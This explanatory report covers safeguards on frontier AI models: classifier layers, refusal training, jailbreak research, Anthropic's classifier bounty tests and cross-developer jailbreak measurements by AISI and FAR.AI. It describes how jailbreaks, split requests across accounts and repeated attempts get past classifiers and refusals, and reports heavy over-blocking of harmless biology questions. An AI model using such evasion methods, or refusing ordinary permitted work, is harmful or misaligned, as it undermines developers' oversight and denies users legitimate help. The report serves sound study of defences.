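# Guardrail circumvention on frontier AI models and the spread of the capabilities they guard

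## Guardrails, jailbreaks and what it means to contain a capability

A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help. The models discussed here are large language models, which answer requests in text and increasingly carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, can write software, search it for weaknesses and explain laboratory biology. Their developers worry most about misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical or biological weapons.

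Both worries have become concrete. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger protections on new models that year because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, in its *Safety overview* (2026), rated it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

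### Dual use

Most of the dangerous knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both harmless and harmful purposes. This complicates the obvious remedy of building models that lack it.

An engineer might ask a model to list the weaknesses in her company's code, learn of a flaw that lets outsiders read files they should not see, and fix it. A criminal with a copy of the code could ask the same question in the same words, get the same answer, and use it to break in. The difference is who is asking and whose systems they have permission to test, which the request does not show.

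The web browser Firefox provides a real case of each. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities. Six months later, the research organisation Epoch AI tested whether a model could attack Firefox. A security fix can lead an attacker to the flaw it repairs, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 used fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to write working exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack) for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

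Biology has the same problem, since the data that helps a model explain vaccines also covers how pathogens work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that removing all such material from the training data would make a model much less useful to scientists, doctors and security staff. Models can also piece together a dangerous ability from harmless-looking parts. So developers mostly leave the capability in the model and add safeguards.

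Guardrails therefore have to allow some requests within a subject and block others. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, its June 2026 general-use model, into four classes. It prohibits uses such as ransomware outright because they help attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, until it has better ways to identify the professionals who routinely do this when a client hires them to test its systems. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools already find, and Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction. Benign work, such as patching known flaws, should be allowed.

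### The layers a request passes through

The frontier models of the large American laboratories are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the developer's service or an authorised provider's. Every request therefore runs on machines that the developer or its partner controls, which gives the developer several chances to intervene. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a typical sequence of these interventions. The developer it describes is imaginary and its system is neater than a real one, but real companies use the same components.

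The first guardrails are access rules, which set who may have an account, what proof of identity the developer asks for, and which version of the model each kind of user gets. A developer might give verified vaccine researchers a version that discusses pathogens more freely. Identity checks also make later penalties more effective, since a user who can open a new account in a minute loses little from a ban. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* documentation describes a milder arrangement for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reroutes requests from accounts that trip its safety checks, and the account holders can regain access to the model by joining a programme called Trusted Access.

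The two forms of Anthropic's June 2026 model show how much can depend on these rules. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive security work.

A request from an accepted user next goes to an input classifier, a separate automated system that blocks requests that look harmful. The classifier may be a second language model instructed to look for harmful content, or a smaller model trained for the job. A third design, the probe, is a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity instead of the text. Probes take little compute and add almost no delay, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model. When a classifier stops a request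 to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older, weaker Claude model handles the request instead. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, so Anthropic sets them to stop many requests that are probably innocent, and calls this the "safety margin".

If the request gets through, the model itself may still decline it. In refusal training, developers show the model examples of requests it should turn down, or reward it for turning them down. This changes how the model behaves but not what it knows. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such training as the first line of defence, finds it not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, and notes that separate monitors on inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models. What a model refuses can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious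 with people it has flagged as potentially high risk.

An output classifier then checks the answer, usually together with the request, because an innocent-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer. Some run while the model is still writing and can stop it partway.

The remaining layer acts after the fact. Developers keep records and search them for patterns that no single request would reveal. Human reviewers look at the hard cases, which is slow and takes away some privacy. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, penalties rise from a temporary suspension to a warning and then a ban, with a report to the authorities in egregious cases. Their hypothetical developer also pays people who report ways around the safeguards, and retrains the model and its classifiers on those reports every 24 hours. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to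 Fable 5* that it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to do this kind of work, and concedes that the policy has real drawbacks with customers.

Engineers call this layering of safeguards "defence in depth", and often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and missed them independently, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But attackers try to undermine that independence by reworking a request until it gets past every layer at once. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer defeated several layers together.

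### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only obtain responses that were probably harmless but blocked as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers fear this kind most because an attack usually takes many steps and the attacker needs help with more than one of them.

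Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary. Clymer and colleagues reserve the term for a recipe, either automatic or trivial for a human to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give. A trick that works on a hundred topics but leaves the model's answers vague or wrong would count as universal under Anthropic's looser wording but not under theirs. This makes it hard to compare reports on whether testers have found a universal jailbreak.

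### What publication removes

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. There are good reasons to publish weights. Users can keep their data private, researchers can study the model's internal workings, and no company can withdraw a tool that others depend on.

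Publishing a model's weights removes nearly all of the layers above. Access rules, classifiers, monitoring and bans depend on control of the machine that runs the model, and after publication the user has that control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that developers can no longer apply such measures universally. A developer may ship a content filter alongside the weights, but the user can leave it switched off. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but it is easy to reverse. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on a few dozen harmful examples was enough.

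Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. A developer that regrets a release can take down the download page, which AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists as a useful response because it slows the spread, but this doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic could turn both models off for every customer, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

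### Containment and its three failures

A dangerous capability is contained when it is available only to people its developer has approved, or only with working safeguards. Containment can fail in three ways: someone can bypass the guardrail, an equally capable model can appear without one, or the model's weights or access to it can leak.

People can gain access to a restricted model without jailbreaking it. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private online chat got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, thought such a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 or so approved companies probably had access.

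A hypothetical timeline shows how the three failures interact. In January, Laboratory A releases a closed model that can do some dangerous thing, X. In August, Laboratory B publishes the weights of a model that does X equally well. In November, someone finds a universal jailbreak for A's model. The jailbreak may get more attention, but containment of X ended in August, seven months after A's release. The table shows variations on this timeline, counted in months from A's release.

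| Invented case | Bypass | Unguarded equal | Leak | X stays contained for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As told above | 10 | 7 | never | 7 months |
| Far stronger guardrail | 30 | 7 | never | 7 months |
| Weak guardrail | 2 | 7 | never | 2 months |
| Strong guardrail, careless contractor | 30 | 7 | 1 | 1 month |

The time in the last column is the smallest of the other three numbers. Work on the guardrail delays only the bypass, so it extends that time only while the bypass is the earliest of the three failures. Only some of these failures are repairable. Laboratory A can patch a jailbreak or cut off an intruder, which restores containment after a gap if nobody has copied the weights, but it can do nothing about Laboratory B.

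Of the ways containment can fail, the one a single company has least power to delay is another developer building an equally capable model. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that the cost of the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling how capabilities spread also becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Toner concludes that containment is worth having mainly as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated that this buffer was four to seven months for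 cyber skills.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, so long as this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues are wary of this approach because a company can rarely verify what a rival's model can do or how well the rival guards it. They add that two models with slightly different strengths may do more damage together than either could alone, and that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people using a poorly guarded model.

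These are good objections to the policy, but they do not change the arithmetic. The timeline assumes that B's model does X equally well, whereas a real company has to guess. The timeline also covers only X, and a guardrail that no longer contains X may still contain something else that B's model cannot do.

### Can it be bypassed, at what cost, and for what gain?

Reports of a jailbreak tend to conflate whether a bypass is possible, how much effort or money it takes, and what the user gains from it.

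There is little dispute that frontier models can be jailbroken. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and expects that someone will eventually find universal ones even for Fable 5. It says it aims to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive.

Testers can measure how much effort it takes to get around a guardrail. Clymer and colleagues propose giving a red team, people paid to attack the safeguards, a set of harmful requests and plotting how many they get answered against the hours they spend. Each answer is scored from 0, for useless, to 1, for as helpful as the unguarded model. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, then compares the total with the time the model's help would save. Suppose the unguarded model would save a novice ten weeks on some harmful project. If getting around the safeguards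 takes twelve weeks, the novice does better without the model, so the guardrail has worked even though it can be broken. If a working jailbreak is posted on a web forum and takes an hour to apply, the same guardrail is nearly useless. The analysis assumes a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, so the result does not carry over to an intelligence service.

Capability gain means what a bypassed model lets a user do beyond what other tools already allow. Anthropic includes it in a draft severity scale for jailbreaks and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell just before then would have given an attacker a formidable capability, assuming nothing else could find it. A model that does the same thing today adds nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning,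 the November jailbreak of Laboratory A's model has no capability gain with respect to X.

The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 centred on this third question. It began when the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic did not deny the bypass, but replied that many less capable models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious stake in that comparison.

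## Why refusals and filters can be bypassed: the constitutional classifier experiments

Researchers have asked since at least 2023 why people can talk safety-trained models out of refusing. Their answers help explain why developers now put separate classifiers around a model. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its own classifiers, including tests that went badly.

### Why refusal training is fragile

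Developers add refusal training after a model already has many capabilities. They first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training leaves gaps.

One reason is that a model's training goals can conflict. Training penalises a model for helping with harmful requests, but also for refusing harmless instructions and for writing text unlike the text it learned from. A prompt can be written so that refusing would violate one of the other goals, and the model sometimes complies instead.

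Wei and colleagues call the other reason mismatched generalisation. The general training text covers far more languages, formats and styles than the safety examples do. A model may therefore understand and answer a request that looks nothing like the ones it learned to refuse.

The study tested 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. Most simple attacks worked on only some of the requests, but for every request, at least one attack got an answer from each model. On a further 317 requests, at least one attack got an answer to 96% from GPT-4 and 99% from Claude. These figures count any on-topic answer, accurate or not, so they show how often refusal failed but give little indication of how much an attacker would have gained.

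Patching one kind of attack did not help much with the others. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained against them, but it also refused a harmless question in the same format, and other kinds of attack still worked. Wei and colleagues did not expect larger models to fix the problem. Some attacks failed on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo only because it could not interpret the disguised request, while GPT-4 could and answered it. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the coverage explanation with a test in which attacks that safety training stops individually succeeded when combined.

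A third explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a model chooses each one based on those before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with versions that had no safety training. When both versions were run on the same harmful answers, their predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that.

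The probability that a model writes a particular harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest, given that token. Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.9 before safety training, for a product of 0.63. If training cuts the first number to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product drops below 0.001 and the model does very well in ordinary tests. But if an attacker gets the model past the first token, it still writes the rest of the answer with probability 0.9.

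A very small change can also make a model look safe. Llama 2 without safety training complied with 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%, because a model trained on a lot of human writing has learned how refusals usually continue.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to explain why training goes no further than this shortcut. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. Given the opening of a refusal, the model predicts the rest fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes it little. The proof assumes that these later predictions are nearly certain. In measurements on two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but the paper treats values around 0.5 as high for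 ordinary prose, so the theorem describes an idealised case.

If the weakness is in the opening of a response, training can also cover what comes after it. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 another round of training that included 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then switches to a refusal. The success rate of attacks aimed at the opening fell from between 42% and 57% to less than 5%. An automated attack of another kind had succeeded 37% of the time and still succeeded 18% of the time after the training.

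Later research has mostly supported the idea of shallow training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) lists several studies that trace refusal to a small part of the network. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as normal in current models, and trains a model to assess the request and reach an explicit decision before it responds. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes more cautiously that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models but does not show that it holds everywhere. Much of the evidence comes from small open-weight models, whose internals researchers can measure, and it is uncertain how far the findings apply to the strongest closed models.

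Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should give them a chance to notice that a request is harmful. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four open-weight reasoning models. A simple probe of a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning predicted with up to 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse. Switching the reasoning on changed the outcome for at most 30% of requests, and in each model it reduced either harmful answers or needless refusals, but not both. Most existing fixes made the models refuse more requests, harmful and harmless alike.

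By contrast, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in several partly safety-trained reasoning models, the internal signs of refusal lasted through most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer. The two results may differ because the models differ, but the reasoning was not a dependable second check in either case.

### Filters built from a written list

In early experiments described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a model on attacks that had worked. They found that what it learned did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. Because of this coverage problem, they turned to classifiers placed around the model.

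The method starts from a constitution, here a plain-language list of the kinds of content the system should allow and forbid. For chemical weapons, allowed content includes explanations of the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden content includes how to purify restricted ones. The allowed categories are essential because a classifier trained only on forbidden material cannot reliably learn what it should let through.

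A language model without refusal training then writes many requests and answers for each category. The developer translates and paraphrases these, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses another model to invent new attacks. The resulting examples cover some of the cases that refusal training misses. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and rerun the process without waiting to collect real examples.

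Sharma and colleagues trained an input classifier and an output classifier on this material. The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. The system cannot retract text the user has already read, so the classifier has to detect harm early, from an unfinished answer.

In a sample of attacks from the constitutional classifier tests, refusal training alone lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because many testers had softened the question so much that they were no longer asking for quite the same information.

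### Three rounds of attack

The main human test ran for two months. Anthropic invited 405 people, and 183 of them actively tried to find a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top prize was $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400, which is why Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required similar detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their attempts.

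One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first because a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. Many of the other high-scoring reports scored well because the grading system rewarded long answers full of loosely related detail.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that refuses this much should be hard to bypass, but it is too restrictive to sell. Anthropic then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. On a large set of machine-generated attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But human testers never attacked this version. They spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, although the paper's summary presents those hours alongside the newer version's low refusal rate.

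In the next test, held over a week in February 2025, anyone could try to make a guarded Claude model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the method, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The page doesn't give a separate refusal rate or compute overhead for this test.

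Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack. Participants learned right away from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week to give participants a fixed target. Both points are fair, though a well-funded attacker would have had more than a week.

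Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found a weakness in the old system. It judged the request and the answer separately, so it could miss harmful content scattered among harmless material, or an answer whose meaning depended on the request. Two such attacks also cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, so a bypassed model may give much worse help than an unguarded one. The size of the loss varied, and better attacks might reduce it.

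The new design reads the answer together with the request. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk" bypasses of each system, which drew answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. Four of the 13 drew answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One bypass of the new design did the same, after 100 hours. The new design also cost 50% more to run than the old filters.

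Anthropic reduced the computing required by screening in two stages. The first stage uses little compute, screens every exchange, and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra compute, so the developer can let it flag many exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which passes on about 5.5% of traffic. This also partly meets Wei and colleagues' demand for sophisticated safeguards, because a probe uses the guarded model's internal representations of the text, which a small separate classifier might fail to interpret correctly on its own.

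Two answers can share a harmless beginning before one turns harmful. If the developer labels each answer as a whole, ordinary training pushes the probe to rate that beginning as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe rated most harmful. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

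| System | Attack effort | Bypasses found | Refusals | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, January 2025 paper | over 3,000 hours | none universal | about 44% of traffic | too high for practical use |
| Practical version, same paper | automated attacks only | 4.4% of attacks succeeded | up 0.38 points | up 23.7% |
| Public demo, February 2025 | about 3,700 hours | four people answered everything, one with a universal jailbreak | not reported | not reported |
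| Next generation, January 2026 | 1,736 hours | one high-risk, none universal | 0.05% of traffic | up about 1% |

The last row shows the best result of the four, but its rate is uncertain because it rests on a single bypass. At the old system's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the new one would have produced 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average. If attempts are independent, a system with the old rate would still have had one or none about 12% of the time. Results also depend on who the attackers are. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate two-stage version, but experts outside the bounty programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort. Government and other outside testers have since attacked newer models.

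The gain in refusals is also smaller than it looks. Anthropic calls the 0.05% rate an 87% drop, measured against the 2025 version's 0.38 percentage points. In Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The big improvement was in overhead, which fell to 3.5% of the older design's.

### Misses and false alarms

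Small changes in the share of benign requests a classifier blocks matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of the benign ones. On an average day, the classifier misses one harmful request and blocks about 50,000 benign ones, so only one in 506 blocked requests is harmful. If it blocked 0.05% of benign requests instead, it would still block about 50 of them for each harmful one, so a developer can't treat a block as proof of bad intent.

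The developer can shift this balance by moving the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99.9% of harmful requests but blocks 5% of benign ones. Each day, it stops roughly one more harmful request but also blocks 450,000 more benign ones. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on what that one harmful request could lead to.

Anthropic at first accepted many false alarms in biology. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions because its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the whole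 model's release by weeks or months.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter. Its staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised text. In the company's tests, biology questions then triggered the switch to a weaker model about 85% less often. People asking about symptoms or lab results should notice the difference most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains of little use for professional drug development.

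A reduction like that can come from loosening the classifier's threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or from teaching the classifier more precisely where the boundary lies, which need not. Anthropic describes mainly the second, and reports checking that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research. But it gives no miss rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% reduction let more harmful requests through, or how many. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though blocks are still more frequent than on its Opus 5 model.

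### Repeated attempts

A filter that misses 1% of attempts can still be bypassed by someone who keeps trying. If each attempt is independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a blocked request gains little, because the classifier will tend to score it the same way. But people learn from failure, and a bypass that works once may keep working. The results of the public demo fit this pattern, since nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the next two.

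Defenders can make the same assumption in their own favour. Purely as an illustration, Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a series of steps, each with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step project would be about 0.6%. That calculation would not hold for a universal jailbreak, since whatever worked on the first step would probably work on the rest.

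Bans limit how many times an attacker can try from one account. If the invented service closes an account at its fifth block, one account gives an attacker slightly under a 5% chance of success, and 100 attempts take about 20 accounts. Staff who notice an account that keeps setting off the classifier can also investigate and retrain the classifier, so the 60th attempt may face a different filter from the first. Anthropic lists both responses among those it could use outside a demo.

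The false alarms limit how strict a ban can be. Suppose the 10 million daily requests come from 500,000 users who send 20 each. If the service closed accounts at the first block, it would shut out about 48,000 innocent people on the first day. If it waited for a third block in one day, it would shut out about 67. Both figures assume that false alarms fall at random, but some users trigger more of them because of their work. A toxicologist, for example, might reach three blocks in a morning.

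### When one request is not enough to go on

Even a filter that interpreted every request correctly could not tell whether some requests were harmful, because that depends on who is asking, which the text alone cannot establish. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure fall sharply. Anthropic has started a verification programme that checks who is asking about such work and gives life scientists more permissive safeguards.

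Divided requests are also difficult to catch because each part may be innocent by any reasonable standard. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning harm, and that person is ten times as likely as other users to ask a certain question. Seeing that question raises the odds only to about one in 10,000, which is too low for any sensible service to block it. But five different such questions from one account, if each counts as separate evidence, raise the odds to about even.

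So the evidence can be strong in total but weak at each point that a filter checks. Checking the whole conversation helps when it contains all the parts, but the system still has to connect them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested this by scattering fragments of harmful aims through long texts. Two versions of a small reasoning model with extra safety training refused every harmful request stated outright, but were less reliable when they had to infer the aim from fragments. The extra training also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1.6% to 36% in one version and 41% in the other.

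Questions asked on different days can be linked through an account's records. But if the five questions come from five accounts that nobody has linked, each one still looks like a one-in-10,000 case.

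## How much effort it takes to break current safeguards

Anthropic organised the classifier tests itself, and they covered only its own models. Two outside organisations have compared safeguards across developers. AISI counts the hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find one.

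### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems. To test safeguards, the institute's staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that gets forbidden answers roughly as accurate as those of an unguarded model of similar ability. They found one in every system whose safeguards they tested.

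The effort needed to break safeguards has varied widely between models. AISI compared two models released six months apart on requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in about 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second's took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

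That rise was measured on one pair of models and one subject. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), whose team at AISI runs these tests, reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. AISI also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

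More capable models resisted attacks only slightly better on average in a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan. AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This effect was tiny next to the 40-fold difference, which AISI attributes mostly to how much work the developer had done on safeguards.

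Expert hours measure something an attacker really has to spend, but Davies calls them a "pretty rough metric". In the 40-fold comparison, the 10 minutes went on finding and applying a weakness that someone else had already published. If nobody had published it, the same safeguards might have held for hours, so the ratio partly reflects what was public at the time. Davies also says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve, so the seven hours may have taken more skill than the 10 minutes, in which case the ratio understates the increase in effort.

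The hours also measure the work of finding a jailbreak, which someone who copies a finished one can skip. A novice starting from scratch would need far longer than AISI's experts and might not be able to use the answers. AISI warns that its comparison measures whether the model complied, not whether the information was accurate or a novice could follow it.

### Four models, the same 1,500 attacks

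In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI tested the same attacks on four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half are for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half make the harmful purpose plain.

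The team assembled 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500 without tailoring them to any particular model.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much. Each attack was therefore tried first on eight requests per domain and dropped from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. The remaining attacks were tried on 24 more requests, and those that worked on at least half were then tried on all 72. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. This is looser than Clymer and colleagues' definition, which requires a recipe that works for any question.

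| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The expert's judgement made a large difference. About 77% of the expert-built attacks were universal against Grok in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the organisation's press release, counts 448 "distinct" jailbreaks of Grok. Since these reuse the same 67 techniques, the total better indicates how easily someone could find a jailbreak than how many separate weaknesses Grok has.

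Biology was the exception for the two weaker models. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. Ten of the red-teamer's attacks worked for biology on the older Grok 4.3, but none of them worked on Grok 4.5. In every other domain, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

When the researchers sent the 360 requests with no jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, but none of those about cyberattacks, explosives or nuclear material. Fable 5's service blocked every request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked almost no chemistry requests at this stage, yet no attack was universal in that domain either, so its other layers must have provided the protection.

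In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, FAR.AI chief executive Adam Gleave gives two reasons why safeguards are stronger for biology than for other areas. Developers started with biology, and safeguards take about a year of testing and revision to become reasonably robust. Harmful biology is also easier to separate from ordinary work than harmful chemical manufacturing is. But Gleave does not think these reasons excuse the weaker models, because the harmful purpose was explicit in many of the requests they answered.

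The zeros are uncertain because they depend on an AI grader, which decided whether each answer was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the grader rarely counted a failure as a success but missed 24% of the real successes, and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of successes under every attack, even an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% bar. The errors cannot be spread that evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 cleared the bar. Still, the grader may have missed some biology jailbreaks, and the high rate of blocked requests is better evidence that biology is well guarded.

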